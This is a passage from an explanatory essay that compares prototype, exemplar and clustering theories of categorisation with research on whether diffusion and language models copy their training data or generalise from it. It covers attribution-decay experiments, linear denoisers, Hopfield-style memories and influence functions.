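A defender could also point out that similarity changes with learning in Nosofsky's model, where people come to attend to some dimensions more than others. But a person's attention weights are a handful of numbers, whereas a network's kernel depends on millions or billions. If photographs of a lighthouse from every angle count as similar under the trained kernel, the network has learned something general about lighthouses, even if it then compares examples. In the system with the explicit list, too, the network learned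 which contexts are alike, and the list supplied the words. When Khandelwal's team replaced the list with simple counts of short word sequences, perplexity improved by only about 0.2.

### A mosaic of patches is not a copy of a work

The patch theory describes a kind of retrieval, but the retrieved patches shrink to less than about five pixels across near the end of generation. A patch that small might show a bit of edge or sky that appears in thousands of photographs, so using it is very different from recalling a particular picture.

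A defender would reply that copying fragments and copying whole images differ only in the size of the window. If the window covers the whole image and stays in place, the formula becomes the ideal denoiser and returns complete training images. With smaller windows, it returns fragments. Windows are larger early in generation, when the overall layout forms, so the layout can come from larger parts of training images. Retrieved patches can also join up. In the texture experiments, Chatillon and colleagues found that their program copied whole regions of the reference image and generated new structure to connect them.

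This is good support for the claim that small convolutional networks work by retrieval. It is much weaker support for an artist's belief that a model holds a copy of their picture, because by the end of generation the pieces are usually too small to count individually as anyone's work.

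## The case that generative models learn abstractions

A denoiser that retrieves ever smaller pieces of its training images is still retrieving, but some denoisers keep no pieces at all. The simplest is a linear denoiser, which can only multiply the noisy pixels by numbers fixed for each noise level, add up the results and add a constant. Levine and Weiss (2026) prove in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that such a denoiser learns only the mean of its training images and their covariance, which records how much each pixel varies and which pixels vary together. The linear denoiser is the closest equivalent in image generation to the prototype model in psychology.

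### A denoiser that learns only averages

When each "image" is a single number, the best linear denoiser is

$$D(y, \sigma) = \mu + \frac{v}{v + \sigma^2}\,(y - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the training set and $v$ its variance. Under heavy noise the fraction is close to 0 and the estimate stays near the mean. Under light noise it is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the input.

The training set in the earlier example contains only 0 and 10, so its mean is 5 and its variance is 25. For a noisy input of 4, the linear denoiser's estimate is 5 − 1/2 = 4.5 at noise 5 and 5 − 25/26 = 4.04 at noise 1. The last column below shows where generation ends if it starts from 4 and lowers the noise through the same four steps as before.

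| Denoiser | Estimate at noise 5 | Estimate at noise 1 | End of generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 4.01 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Linear | 4.50 | 4.04 | 4.35 |

The ideal denoiser ends at a stored point, whereas the linear denoiser ends at a value that was not in the training set. Over many runs, the linear denoiser's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 5, so 3, 8 and 12 are all ordinary results.

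A denoiser that used only the mean, a bare prototype, would estimate the mean for every input, and every run would end there. The linear denoiser also uses the covariance, which describes how members of the category differ. Suppose the training images have two pixels each and are (0, 0) and (10, 10). Given the noisy image (4, 8) at noise 5, the linear denoiser estimates (5.67, 5.67). It replaces the two pixels with their average, 6, because they always matched in training, and then moves a third of the way back to the mean of 5.

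Levine and Weiss trained a linear denoiser on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, used it to generate artificial images, and trained a second linear denoiser only on those. Given the same starting noise, the two denoisers produced very similar pictures, because the artificial images had the same mean and covariance as the photographs. These two statistics give only a limited description of a face.

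More flexible denoisers retain more information about the training data. If the denoiser is a polynomial of degree $d$, Levine and Weiss prove that its outputs depend on the first $2d$ moments of the training data. Moments are averages of products of pixel values. The first gives the mean, the second the covariance, and higher ones capture finer features such as whether the data form one cluster or several. A summary of the training data can therefore be much richer than a prototype, though a long enough list of moments would determine every individual image.

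### How closely trained networks resemble it

Real denoisers are close to linear for much of the generation process. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (Wang and Vastola, 2024) compares the corrections that three pretrained networks make to noisy images with the corrections given by several formulas. The networks were trained on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), human faces and animal faces. At noise levels above about 1.08, which are most of them, the linear formula accounted for more than 99% of each network's correction.

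This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the ideal denoiser is also nearly linear under heavy noise, which obscures which training image lies beneath it. Wang and Vastola show mathematically that the two formulas almost coincide at these noise levels, where the ideal one fitted the networks slightly better. These easy cases don't distinguish the theories, just as ordinary members didn't in the psychologists' experiments.

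At lower noise the theories make different predictions, and the ideal denoiser fitted worse than the linear formula on all three datasets. During generation, the networks also diverged earlier and much further from the ideal denoiser's path than from the linear formula's. Starting from the same noise, the linear formula produced final pictures with the networks' colours, backgrounds and layout but without their edges and textures. Wang and Vastola replaced the first 15–30% of the generation steps with a single calculation from the mean and covariance, and picture quality stayed close to the best then reported.

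They also tested models that fall between storing one average and storing one record per image. They sorted the training images into clusters and gave each cluster its own mean and covariance. With one cluster, this model is the linear denoiser, and with one cluster per image it is the ideal denoiser. At most noise levels, adding clusters improved the match with the trained network. At low noise, the match improved up to about 100 clusters for CIFAR-10 and 200 to 500 for handwritten digits, then got worse. With 100 clusters, each one summarises about 500 CIFAR-10 images. The closest equivalent in psychology is models that store several partial averages per category.

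However, the networks are not literally collections of averages. In one set of tests at very low noise, a network made almost no correction to images on the lines between three similar digits or inside the triangle they formed, whereas the cluster formulas pulled these blends towards one centre or another. The network's generation process can therefore end at any of these blends, and Wang and Vastola suggest that this may be one way it produces new images.

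Networks also seem to pass through a prototype-like stage during training. Wang and Vastola found that, at lower noise, networks first approached the linear formula, then moved slightly away from it as they learned more structure. Smith and Minda reported a similar order in students sorting nonsense words, though students and networks have little else in common.

### Two sets of faces, one set of pictures

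Evidence for abstraction comes from an experiment in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (Kadkhodaie et al., 2023). The researchers removed duplicates from a collection of face photographs and drew pairs of non-overlapping sets from it, with 1 to 100,000 images per set. They trained one network on each set and gave both networks in each pair the same starting noise.

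When two networks were trained on different sets of 1 to 100 photographs, each produced near-copies of its own training images, so their outputs differed. With 1,000 photographs per network, the outputs resembled particular training photographs but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that resembled no photograph in either training set. The networks also denoised training photographs and new photographs equally well.

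The two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 images agreed because both sets were samples of the same kind of image. If the networks had worked by recalling whole photographs, they should have disagreed, since they had no training images in common. This evidence suggests that a model's picture of a face depends on what faces are like and hardly at all on which faces it trained on.

Two networks may need to share less structure than the pictures suggest to agree this well. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2026) attributes much of the agreement to the mean and covariance of the training data, which are almost the same in any two large samples from one collection. Even two linear denoisers trained on such samples would agree if they started from the same noise. But linear denoisers do not produce convincing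 faces, so agreement on the details that make a face look real needs a further explanation.

The agreement also weakens at low noise levels. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, reproduced the experiment and then tested how each network removed small amounts of noise added to clean photographs. With heavy noise, networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces corrected the picture in almost the same direction. At the lowest noise level tested, the similarity between the two directions was only 0.55, where 1 means identical. So even with training sets this large, the fine detail depended somewhat on which faces a network had seen.

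Pavlova and Wei then tested directly for stored images. They corrupted a photograph, had the network clean it, and repeated both steps on the result. A network trained on 10 faces kept returning to the same training image, even when the photograph showed a face outside its training set. Hintzman's memory model settled on a stored name in much the same way. The network trained on 100,000 faces did not keep returning to one training image, and its second cleaned image was considerably further from its first.

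### What the networks learn, and what their designers build in

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also examined how their networks remove noise. For any given input $y$, they could write the network's output as

$$f(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(e_k \cdot y)\,e_k$$

Each $e_k$ is a pattern the size of the image, the bracketed term measures how much of that pattern the noisy image contains, and $\lambda_k$ is usually a number between 0 and 1. The network breaks the noisy image into patterns, keeps the ones that stand out from the noise, and shrinks the rest. A linear denoiser does the same with one fixed list of patterns, whereas the trained networks use patterns that change with the image. These patterns look like ripples that run along the outlines of objects and fill the smooth areas between them.

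This account of abstraction is more concrete than "the general look of a face". The network has learned that pictures consist of smooth regions with smooth edges, and it uses this to separate the picture from the noise. The team trained networks on artificial images for which theory shows that such ripples are the best possible patterns, and these networks removed noise almost as well as possible.

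They then trained networks on artificial images for which other patterns would work better. The networks mostly found those patterns but kept some of the ripples, which made them less accurate. So part of what looks like learned knowledge about photographs is a bias of this kind of network that happens to suit photographs.

Small changes in a network's design can stop it from generalising. Levine and Weiss trained five versions of one network on the same 1,000 celebrity photographs. They varied, among other things, the number of pooling layers, which shrink the image so that each output pixel can depend on a wider area of it. With the usual three pooling layers, the network produced new faces. With four it mostly copied training photographs, and with two the faces were badly distorted. Because all five versions had the same training data, the data alone cannot explain why some generalised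 and others copied.

### Switching off the parts that saw an image

Kadkhodaie's experiment replaced the whole training set, but people in copyright disputes usually ask about attribution. They want to know which training items, if removed, would have changed a given output. The direct way to find out is to remove an item, retrain the model from scratch, and generate from the same noise. Doing this for every image in a large training set would take too much computing to be feasible.

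In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT found a way to remove a training image's influence without retraining. They build a generator from many smaller diffusion models, usually 22, and average their predictions at every step. Each smaller model trains on about half of the images, and each image goes to its own combination of models. To remove an image, they switch off every model that trained on it.

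With four parts and six images, for example, image A could go to parts 1 and 2, B to 1 and 3, C to 1 and 4, D to 2 and 3, E to 2 and 4, and F to 3 and 4. Switching off parts 1 and 2 removes all of A's influence, while parts 3 and 4 have together been trained on every other image. Because each image has a different combination of the same size, removing one image never completely removes another. Twenty-two parts allow 705,432 combinations of eleven, far more than the experiments needed.

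Dai and Gifford regenerate a picture from the same noise once for each training image, leaving that image out of the training data. The picture's counterfactual radius is the distance between the original and the most different of these alternatives. If the radius is zero, no single training image was needed to produce the picture.

The full results appeared in *Nature Communications* in August 2026 as *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes 24 of these ensembles, trained on 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The radius shrank according to an inverse power law, so each doubling of the training set divided the radius by the same factor. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay.

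Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* also reports tests in which each removal took out every photograph of one person, for six ensembles, or every work by one artist, for two. One ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture that most resembled a painting from the 1400s, perhaps by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. The picture changed substantially when Campin's works were removed. Another ensemble, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced a picture that hardly changed when the works of its closest match, Thomas Jones, were removed.

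The same experiments tested whether the training image most similar to an output is also the one that influenced it most. In the 2024 work, an ensemble trained on 8,192 handwritten digits sometimes produced a digit very close to one in its training set, yet removing that training digit did not visibly change the output. In the journal article, the share of cases in which the most similar training image was not the most influential approached 100% as training sets grew, Kaptur reports. The side-by-side comparisons that artists offer as evidence are therefore a poor guide to which training image influenced a picture.

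When Dai and Gifford restricted every pixel to pure black or white, so that two pictures could match exactly, only 14 of 3,731 generated digits stayed identical whichever group of training images they removed. For colour pictures, they required only that no removal make a visible difference. By extending the trend in their results, they estimated that an ensemble trained on 100 million images would meet this looser standard, but that is about 600 times more images than they had in their largest training set.

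### What removing one source cannot detect

A model can store an image exactly without depending on any one source. Suppose an ideal denoiser is trained on a thousand copies of 0 and a thousand copies of 10, each from a different website. Generation from 4 ends at exactly 0. Removing any one copy leaves 999 others and changes the weights by a fraction of a percent, so the result is the same. In a test that removes one source at a time, the output is not attributable to any source, even though it is an exact copy and the model is a pure exemplar model.

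Pictures on the web exist in many copies. Some news coverage suggested that a generator could reproduce the Mona Lisa without having trained on it. Kaptur points out that the example is not in the article, and that removing one file does not remove a painting that survives in reproductions, crops and descriptions. Dai accepts much of this. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), he allows that a model could still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* after all of David Hockney's work was removed, as long as traces of the painting remained elsewhere in the data.

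Dai and Gifford acknowledged in 2024 that they never remove several sources at once. They now conjecture that redundancy explains attribution decay in general, because the features that shape a picture recur across many training images and remain when one image is removed. If so, deleting duplicates from a training set, which developers do to reduce copying, might make the outputs easier to attribute, but nobody has yet shown this.

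Features shared across training images probably explain attribution decay better than duplicate images do, since the experiments removed whole people and whole artists at a time. But shared features do not have to be abstractions. In the patch theory of Kamb and Ganguli, a network assembles pictures from fragments only a few pixels wide, and thousands of photographs might supply the same fragment of sky. Removing one photograph, or one photographer, would not change the result in that case either. Attribution decay is strong evidence against recall of whole images, but it does not show whether the model stores common fragments or a general summary.

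It also gives no reason to think the training images don't matter collectively. Asked whether the findings free AI companies from blame, Dai replied that if every artwork were taken out, "obviously the model wouldn't exist".

### From ensembles to ordinary models

In this kind of ensemble, each image influences only about half of the parts, and averaging dilutes whatever one part may have memorised. Commercial image generators are single large networks trained on all the images, so they have no such dilution. The ensemble could therefore depend less on individual images than the systems named in lawsuits.

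Dai and Gifford have checked this at small scale. In 2024 they trained 385 ordinary models on 384 images, one on the full set and the others each with a different image left out. For each of 1,024 outputs, they listed the eight most influential training images and the eight that looked most similar. The two lists overlapped for 283 outputs when they measured influence by retraining and for 272 when they measured it by switching off parts of an ensemble, against about 159 expected by chance. For the journal article they trained 1,282 ordinary models on small sets of digits, and the radius still shrank as the sets grew. It also shrank when they removed a constant share of the data, and when the models responded to written prompts.

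Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence from larger models in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*. They trained standard diffusion models on between 10 and 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. For each training set size, they trained four models on different random selections, then estimated how much a generated picture reveals about which model produced it. Once the models had stopped copying, doubling the training set roughly halved the part of this quantity due to the choice of photographs. The total fell towards a floor due partly to random differences between training runs.

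This measures dependence on the whole selection, whereas Dai and Gifford remove one source at a time. Both support the same conclusion, and Pai's models contain no special parts. The remaining gap is scale. Commercial generators train on around a billion images and respond to prompts that may name a particular work. They also still occasionally produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of roughly one in a million by the figure Kaptur takes from the journal article. Influence can decline on average even if the model has stored a small number of images.

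James Grimmelmann, a lawyer at Cornell quoted by MIT, says that if attribution worked, it would show whether an output resembles a protected work because of copying or coincidence. He concludes that because it will probably fail for the models people care about, courts and engineers will have to assess copying in other ways. Gifford goes further and argues that the models are creative and are "not simply copying what they are fed". He thinks companies should adopt the technique to show that their outputs do not derive from particular people or works. The thousand copies of 0 are a reason for caution, because a company could use the same test to certify that an exact copy of a widely reproduced picture does not derive from it.

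### Recall and reasoning in language models

Whether attribution decays in the same way in large language models is an open question. Researchers have instead estimated the influence of individual documents with a method called influence functions. They ask how the model's answer to a query $q$ would change if a training document $d$ counted slightly more, and approximate the result without retraining:

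$$I(d, q) = \nabla_w \log p(q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \left(-\nabla_w L(d)\right)$$

The last term is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights, and the first is the direction that would make the answer more probable. $H$ describes how sharply the training error rises as the weights move, so its inverse accounts for some weights shifting more easily than others. A document has a large positive influence if learning from it would also have helped with the answer. Domingos's path kernel compares gradients similarly but sums the comparisons over all of training, whereas influence functions use only the final weights.

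Laura Ruis and colleagues applied this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They estimated how 2.5 billion tokens of training text influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. The models answered factual questions and questions that required simple mathematical reasoning, such as calculating the slope of a line.

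For factual questions, the influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For reasoning questions, the models relied less on any single document. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that used different numbers. The most influential documents usually did not contain the answer, but many showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or in code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by combining procedures learned from many documents, and that this is unlike retrieval.

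The contrast between the two kinds of question is the most persuasive part, because the same models and method produced both patterns. Influence functions are only approximate for networks of this size, and the team searched only a sample of the training text, so they may have missed a document with a particular answer. A defender of exemplars could also reply that learning to find slopes from hundreds of worked examples is what Ambridge meant by analogy. Influence scores cannot show whether the model holds a general method or compares each new problem with many old ones, though they do count against the idea that it looks up a stored solution.

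Solutions to newly written problems count against that idea more directly. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the company's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with a search for proofs, solved three of the six problems at that year's Olympiad. People first translated the problems into a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Because the problems were new, AlphaProof could hardly have stored their solutions. It may still have built its proofs from techniques in older ones, much as a patch mosaic builds a new picture from old fragments. But the steps of a valid proof must all fit together, and there are far too many possible combinations to try blindly. To find valid ones, AlphaProof must have learned something general about which steps are worth trying.

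## The case that the same model does both

The language models Ruis and colleagues studied seemed to retrieve facts but to generalise when they reasoned. Neither a pure prototype theory nor a pure exemplar theory explains why one model would do both. Psychologists faced a similar problem with people, and several built models in which memory can hold a category as a single average, a complete list of its examples, or anything in between.

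### Between one average and a full list

Wolf Vanpaemel and Gert Storms's varying abstraction model sorts the members of a category into groups and replaces each group with its average. It then compares a new item with these averages just as an exemplar model compares it with stored members:

$$S_A(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K_A} s(x, m_{A,k})$$

Here $K_A$ is the number of groups in category A and $m_{A,k}$ is the average of group $k$. If there is only one group, the sum is just the similarity to the category's mean, and the formula is the prototype model. If every item is its own group, each average is a stored member, and the formula is the exemplar model.

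In the earlier worked example, category A had members 1, 2 and 9, category B had 5, 6 and 7, and the probe was 9. Suppose 1 and 2 form one group, 9 stays alone, and B has a single group. The evidence for A is $e^{-7.5} + e^0 = 1.0006$ and the evidence for B is $e^{-3} = 0.0498$, so the grouped model answers A with 95% probability, compared with 12% for the prototype model and 83% for the exemplar model. It classifies 9 correctly using three stored points instead of the exemplar model's six.

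Four items can be grouped in 15 ways and five items in 52, so an experiment with five items in one category and four in the other allows 780 models. In *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms fitted all 780 to 30 data sets from Medin and Schaffer's design, which has categories of these sizes. Twenty-five models came first on at least one data set. The exemplar model came first only twice but had the best average rank, and the prototype model never came first. When people had to answer against a deadline, however, the prototype model came second to a slight modification of itself.

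### How many groups to form

The varying abstraction model doesn't specify how a learner chooses a grouping. Love, Medin (who had argued for exemplars in 1978) and Gureckis (2004) proposed a simple procedure in their model SUSTAIN, which starts with one cluster and adds another only after a surprise. If the model has a cluster of small birds and a cluster of four-legged mammals, it will mistake a bat for a bird. When corrected, it creates a new cluster centred on the bat, which later bats can join. Some categories need more than one average. Spoons, for example, tend to be large and wooden or small and steel, and their average falls between the two kinds.

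If people give exceptions their own clusters, they should remember them unusually well. In three experiments reported in *Schematic influences on category learning and recognition memory* (2004), people remembered items better when the items broke a rule, and the more obvious the rule, the better they remembered the exceptions. Exemplar models could not account for these results, but a clustering model could.

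John Anderson's rational model of 1990 turns the choice into a calculation. Before considering what the next item looks like, the model gives each existing cluster a probability in proportion to its size:

$$P(\text{cluster } k) = \frac{M_k}{i - 1 + \alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new cluster}) = \frac{\alpha}{i - 1 + \alpha}$$

Here $M_k$ is the number of items already in cluster $k$, $i$ is the position of the new item in the sequence, and $\alpha$ sets how readily new clusters form. The model multiplies each cluster's probability by how well the item fits that cluster. Anderson treated the category label as another feature, so all categories had to share one set of clusters.

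*Unifying Rational Models of Categorization via the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process* (Griffiths, Canini and colleagues, 2007) removed this restriction by letting each category have its own number of clusters. The result is a prototype model as $\alpha$ approaches zero, because every category has one cluster, and an exemplar model as $\alpha$ grows without limit, because every item has its own cluster. At values in between, the number of clusters depends on the training items.

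They tested this on Smith and Minda's second experiment, in which 16 people sorted 14 nonsense words over 40 rounds. Each category had a prototype, five words that differed from the prototype by one letter, and an exception that shared only one letter with the prototype. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and, within a cluster, every possible frequency of each letter is equally plausible at the start. After one round, putting all seven words of category A in one cluster is 1.4 times as probable as giving the exception its own cluster. After two rounds, the separate cluster is about 14 times as probable, because the exception has appeared twice in the same unlikely form.

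People took much longer than this idealised learner, so Griffiths and colleagues fitted the model's starting assumptions and a guessing rate to each person. They divided the 40 rounds into ten stages. From the fourth stage onwards, their model fitted people's answers at least as well as the prototype and exemplar models did, and it was the only one of the three to reproduce the change in how people treated the exceptions. Around the fourth stage, the model went from one cluster per category to two, one for the words near the prototype and one for the exception. Smith and Minda had described this change as a shift from prototypes to exemplars, but in the clustering model only the exception becomes an exemplar.

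The same idea works in a program that generates images. Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024), in *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses images into short codes and rebuilds them, to organise its codes around 500 learned prototypes. It trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, or 120 per prototype. The prototypes looked like blurry digits, and the images generated from them looked like new digits. Different digits also formed clearer clusters than in an ordinary autoencoder, although neither network had labels. The benefit depended on how simple the boundaries between categories were.

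### The replies to Ambridge

Linguists reached a similar position when they debated Ambridge's claim that speakers store only examples. The commentary *What does a radical exemplar view not predict?* points out that some categories are much harder to learn than others from the same number of examples. Schuler, Kodner and Caplan (2020) argued that brains and machines store both examples and abstractions. Ambridge agreed with the critics who called the choice between examples and abstractions something of a false dichotomy.

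Kyle Mahowald, George Kachergis and Michael Frank replied with the example of language models. As Misra and Kim summarise their argument, a model such as BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words, fits neither pure account. BERT's weights hold a compressed form of its training text, so it doesn't store individual sentences or start with explicit grammatical categories.

Misra and Kim tested this account with invented words. Following a design by Kim and Paul Smolensky, they gave BERT two sentences such as "I saw a wug run" and "that book was very dax!" They then adjusted only the embeddings of the two new words, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the network. The noun *wug* should then be more probable than the adjective *dax* in a sentence like "they can find the ___", and it usually was.

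Misra and Kim plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, along with those of 500 familiar words from each word class. During training, *wug* moved towards the known nouns and *dax* towards the known adjectives, wherever they had started. The researchers then picked random points from the region that each class occupied on the plot, converted them back into embeddings, and used them as new words without training them. BERT chose the right word 70% to 93% of the time, depending on the pair of classes, compared with 50% for guessing.

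So being in the right region is enough to make a new word behave largely like a noun, even without example sentences. This favours an abstraction, because no particular noun has to be involved. But the region is where the known nouns ended up during training, and a full list of nouns would define it just as well as an average. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found the same ambiguity in LLaMA3-70B, a much larger model. They sorted its representations of everyday objects into categories such as animals and food. Comparing each object with the category averages was right about 91% of the time, and comparing it with individual members worked about equally well.

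### One set of weights, two kinds of memory

An associative memory shows how a network without a list can keep some items whole and average others. In the kind that John Hopfield described in 1982, each unit has the value +1 or −1. To store a pattern, the network strengthens the connection between every two units that have the same value in it and weakens the connection between units that differ. All patterns share the same connections. To recall one, the network starts from a partial or noisy pattern, and each unit repeatedly switches to the sign of its total input:

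$$h_i = \sum_\mu q_\mu\, x_i^\mu$$

Here $x_i^\mu$ is the value of unit $i$ in stored pattern $\mu$. The overlap $q_\mu$ is the share of positions at which that pattern matches the network's current state, minus the share at which it differs. In effect, each stored pattern pushes the network toward its own values, with more weight the closer it is to the current state. Hintzman's memory model also weighted its records by similarity, but it had to store them separately.

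Suppose a concept has a central pattern, which physicists call the archetype, and the network stores only noisy examples of it, each with 20% of its values reversed at random. In a large network, two such examples match at 68% of positions and differ at 32%, so their overlap is 0.36. If the network starts at one of the examples, that example pushes the network toward its own values with a strength of 1, and each of the others pushes it toward theirs with a strength of 0.36.

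With three examples, the combined vote of the other two is at most 0.72, which is less than the first example's own vote of 1, so the network recalls the first example exactly. With ten examples, there are nine other votes. At a position where the first example has a reversed value, on average 7.2 of the nine have the archetype's value and 1.8 do not, which gives a net vote of 5.4 × 0.36 = 1.94 against the example. Most of its reversed values therefore switch back. A single update reduces its differences from the archetype from 20% of positions to about 2%, so the network recalls a pattern close to the archetype, which it never stored.

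The result also depends on how often an example appears and how unusual it is:

| What the network has stored | Example's own vote | Greatest possible vote against it | What it recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 varied examples | 1 | 0.72 | The example |
| 10 varied examples | 1 | 3.24 (average 1.94) | Nearly the archetype |
| The same 10, with one present four times | 4 | 3.24 | The repeated example |
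| The same 10, with one unusual (overlap 0.1 with the rest) | 1 | 0.90 | The unusual example |

One network could contain all four cases at once if the concepts had little in common and were too few to interfere with each other. In 1990, José Fontanari analysed the change from recalling examples to recalling concepts. Elena Agliari, Adriano Barra and colleagues later found a similar critical number of examples in restricted Boltzmann machines, an early kind of generative network.

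Hopfield's rule for setting the connections is much simpler than gradient descent, so these numbers do not apply to modern models. But they show that a network can keep one item whole and average others without two memory systems or a mechanism for choosing between them.

### Diffusion models as associative memories

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, treat training a diffusion model as storing memories and generating a picture as trying to recall one. They start from a quantity called energy, which is low where the noisy training data are dense:

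$$E(y) = -2\sigma^2 \log \sum_i e^{-\|y - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

Generation moves a picture downhill in energy as the noise $\sigma$ falls. This energy has the same formula as that of a modern Hopfield network whose memories are the training images. If the only training points are 0 and 10, the energy has a single valley, at 5, when $\sigma$ is at least 5. Below that, the valley splits into two, which move towards 0 and 10 as the noise falls. A valley that matches no stored item, such as the one at 5, is called a spurious state. Designers of associative memories regarded spurious states as faults, but Pham and colleagues see them as the first sign that a model can produce something new.

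The team trained diffusion models on digits, clothing, small colour photographs and churches, using 38 training set sizes for each collection, from two images to the whole set. They generated four times as many pictures as each model had trained on and sorted them into three classes. A picture counted as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was below a threshold, set from the gap between two clear peaks in the distribution of these distances. It counted as spurious if it was not memorised but closely matched another generated picture, which suggests that the model repeatedly produced similar pictures. The rest counted as generalised.

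As the training sets grew, memorised pictures became rarer and generalised ones more common, while spurious pictures were most common around the changeover. One model trained on clothing repeatedly produced a shirt with a single sleeve, although its training shirts had two sleeves or none. At training-set sizes near the changeover, the same network produced all three classes of picture, which is the most direct evidence that one diffusion model can copy some images and generalise from others.

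The theory does not fully explain the experimental results. In the formula, the valley at 5 disappears once the noise is low, so a network that learned the formula exactly would still end up at 0 or 10. A spurious picture that survives to the end must therefore arise because a real network departs from the formula. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the network determines how such pictures arise, and do not claim that they are blends of training images. The one-sleeved shirt also looks like the three-armed tops that Kamb and Ganguli explained by the retrieval of small patches, so it need not be an abstraction in the psychologists' sense.

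Pham and colleagues also looked for the three classes in Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts. The energy curved steeply in most directions for a picture they considered memorised and was much flatter for one they considered generalised. Intermediate pictures resembled the training image but differed in details such as the rug or curtains. The team picked these examples by hand, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

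### When fitting a single item is worth it

*Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) describes two old algorithms that treat exceptions in opposite ways. Both shorten the list of stored examples used by a program that gives each new item the label of its closest stored example. Condensing goes through the training items and keeps each one that the items already kept would misclassify, so it collects exceptions. Editing deletes any item that its neighbours would misclassify, on the assumption that it is noise.

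Vitaly Feldman, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), worked out when exceptions are worth keeping. His argument is about long-tailed data, in which a few kinds of item are common and many are rare. Suppose someone trains a program to name birds from 1,000 photographs. Half of all bird photographs show pigeons, and each of 500 other species makes up 0.1%. On average, about 184 species will appear exactly once in the training set. A program that treats these single photographs as noise will misname those species whenever they come up again, which adds about 18 percentage points to its error rate.

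If the other half of all photographs is instead spread over 500,000 species, almost 500 of them will appear once in training. Each makes up only one in a million photographs, so ignoring them all lowers accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points. In either case, the learner cannot tell from a single photograph whether its species will come up again, so if the data might have a substantial tail, the best policy is to fit every example, including some that turn out to be useless. Feldman proved that, under these conditions, any learner that fails to fit its rare training items has a higher error on new ones. He and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing the examples that image classifiers had memorised from the training data reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

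Feldman's argument explains why a single model should treat common and rare items differently, but it concerns labels. To name a rare bird correctly, a program has to connect something about that one photograph with the species name, but it doesn't need to be able to redraw the photograph. A generator that learned a bird's colours and shape from a single picture would fit the argument without copying the picture. Near-exact copies therefore need some further explanation, such as repetition in the training data.

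### Does the mixed view predict anything?

Each pure theory predicts the same outcome for every training item, whereas the mixed view predicts that the outcome varies within one model, depending on how often an item appeared, how varied its neighbours were and how distinctive it was. A picture repeated a thousand times should be easier to copy from the model than any one of a thousand different lighthouse photographs. If the variety of neighbours made no difference when the number of appearances was held constant, the mixed view would be wrong.

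Critics can still object that a theory allowing every degree of abstraction will fit any result. This is a fair criticism of the comparison of 780 models. Vanpaemel and colleagues chose each winner by how well it fit people's answers, so having 25 winners may partly reflect chance.

Lee and Vanpaemel (2007), in *Exemplars, Prototypes, Similarities and Rules in Category Representation*, used a stricter method on 30 data sets from Nosofsky's group. They scored each representation by its average fit over all settings of its parameters, which penalises a model that fits well only after careful tuning. The best representations still ranged from pure exemplars to pure prototypes, and two people who did the same task ended up near opposite extremes. For two other data sets, the best models averaged very dissimilar items, which made little sense. Lee and Vanpaemel's explanation was that people ignored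 the outlying items, which even this flexible family of models cannot represent.

The clustering model of Griffiths and colleagues answers the objection better, because the training items determine how many clusters each category is likely to have. Still, a single mechanism might be enough. Zubek and Kuncheva's *Abstraction and Generalization* compares four models of adjustable abstraction with prototype and exemplar models on three artificial and three natural sets of categories. The varying abstraction model did well on categories that called for different amounts of abstraction, but so did an ordinary exemplar model with adjusted sensitivity. Good performance at both extremes of abstraction therefore does not show that a learner has formed averages.

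The mixed view's use of distinctiveness is also weak. If researchers call an item distinctive only after a model has copied it, the explanation is circular. To avoid this, they would have to measure distinctiveness beforehand, for example by an item's distance from its nearest neighbours in the training set, and then check whether the model copied the most distinctive items.

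## When an image model stops generalising and starts copying

A diffusion model that produces new faces early in training can start copying its training photographs if the same training continues. Whether a model seems to abstract or to store can therefore depend on when its developers stop training it.

Training always pushes a model towards the ideal denoiser, and so towards copying. Researchers have given three reasons why most models never reach that ideal: the network is too small for its dataset, training ends before copying begins, or the network's design leads it to a different solution.

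### Why the training objective rewards copying

Suppose the training numbers from the earlier example, 0 and 10, were sampled from a large, normally distributed population with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. The linear denoiser is then the best possible denoiser for that population. The table compares it with the ideal denoiser when both remove noise of level 1 from the training numbers and from a new number, 3.

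| Denoiser | Average squared error on 0 and 10 | Average squared error on 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Almost 0 | About 9.4 |
| Linear | 0.96 | 0.93 |

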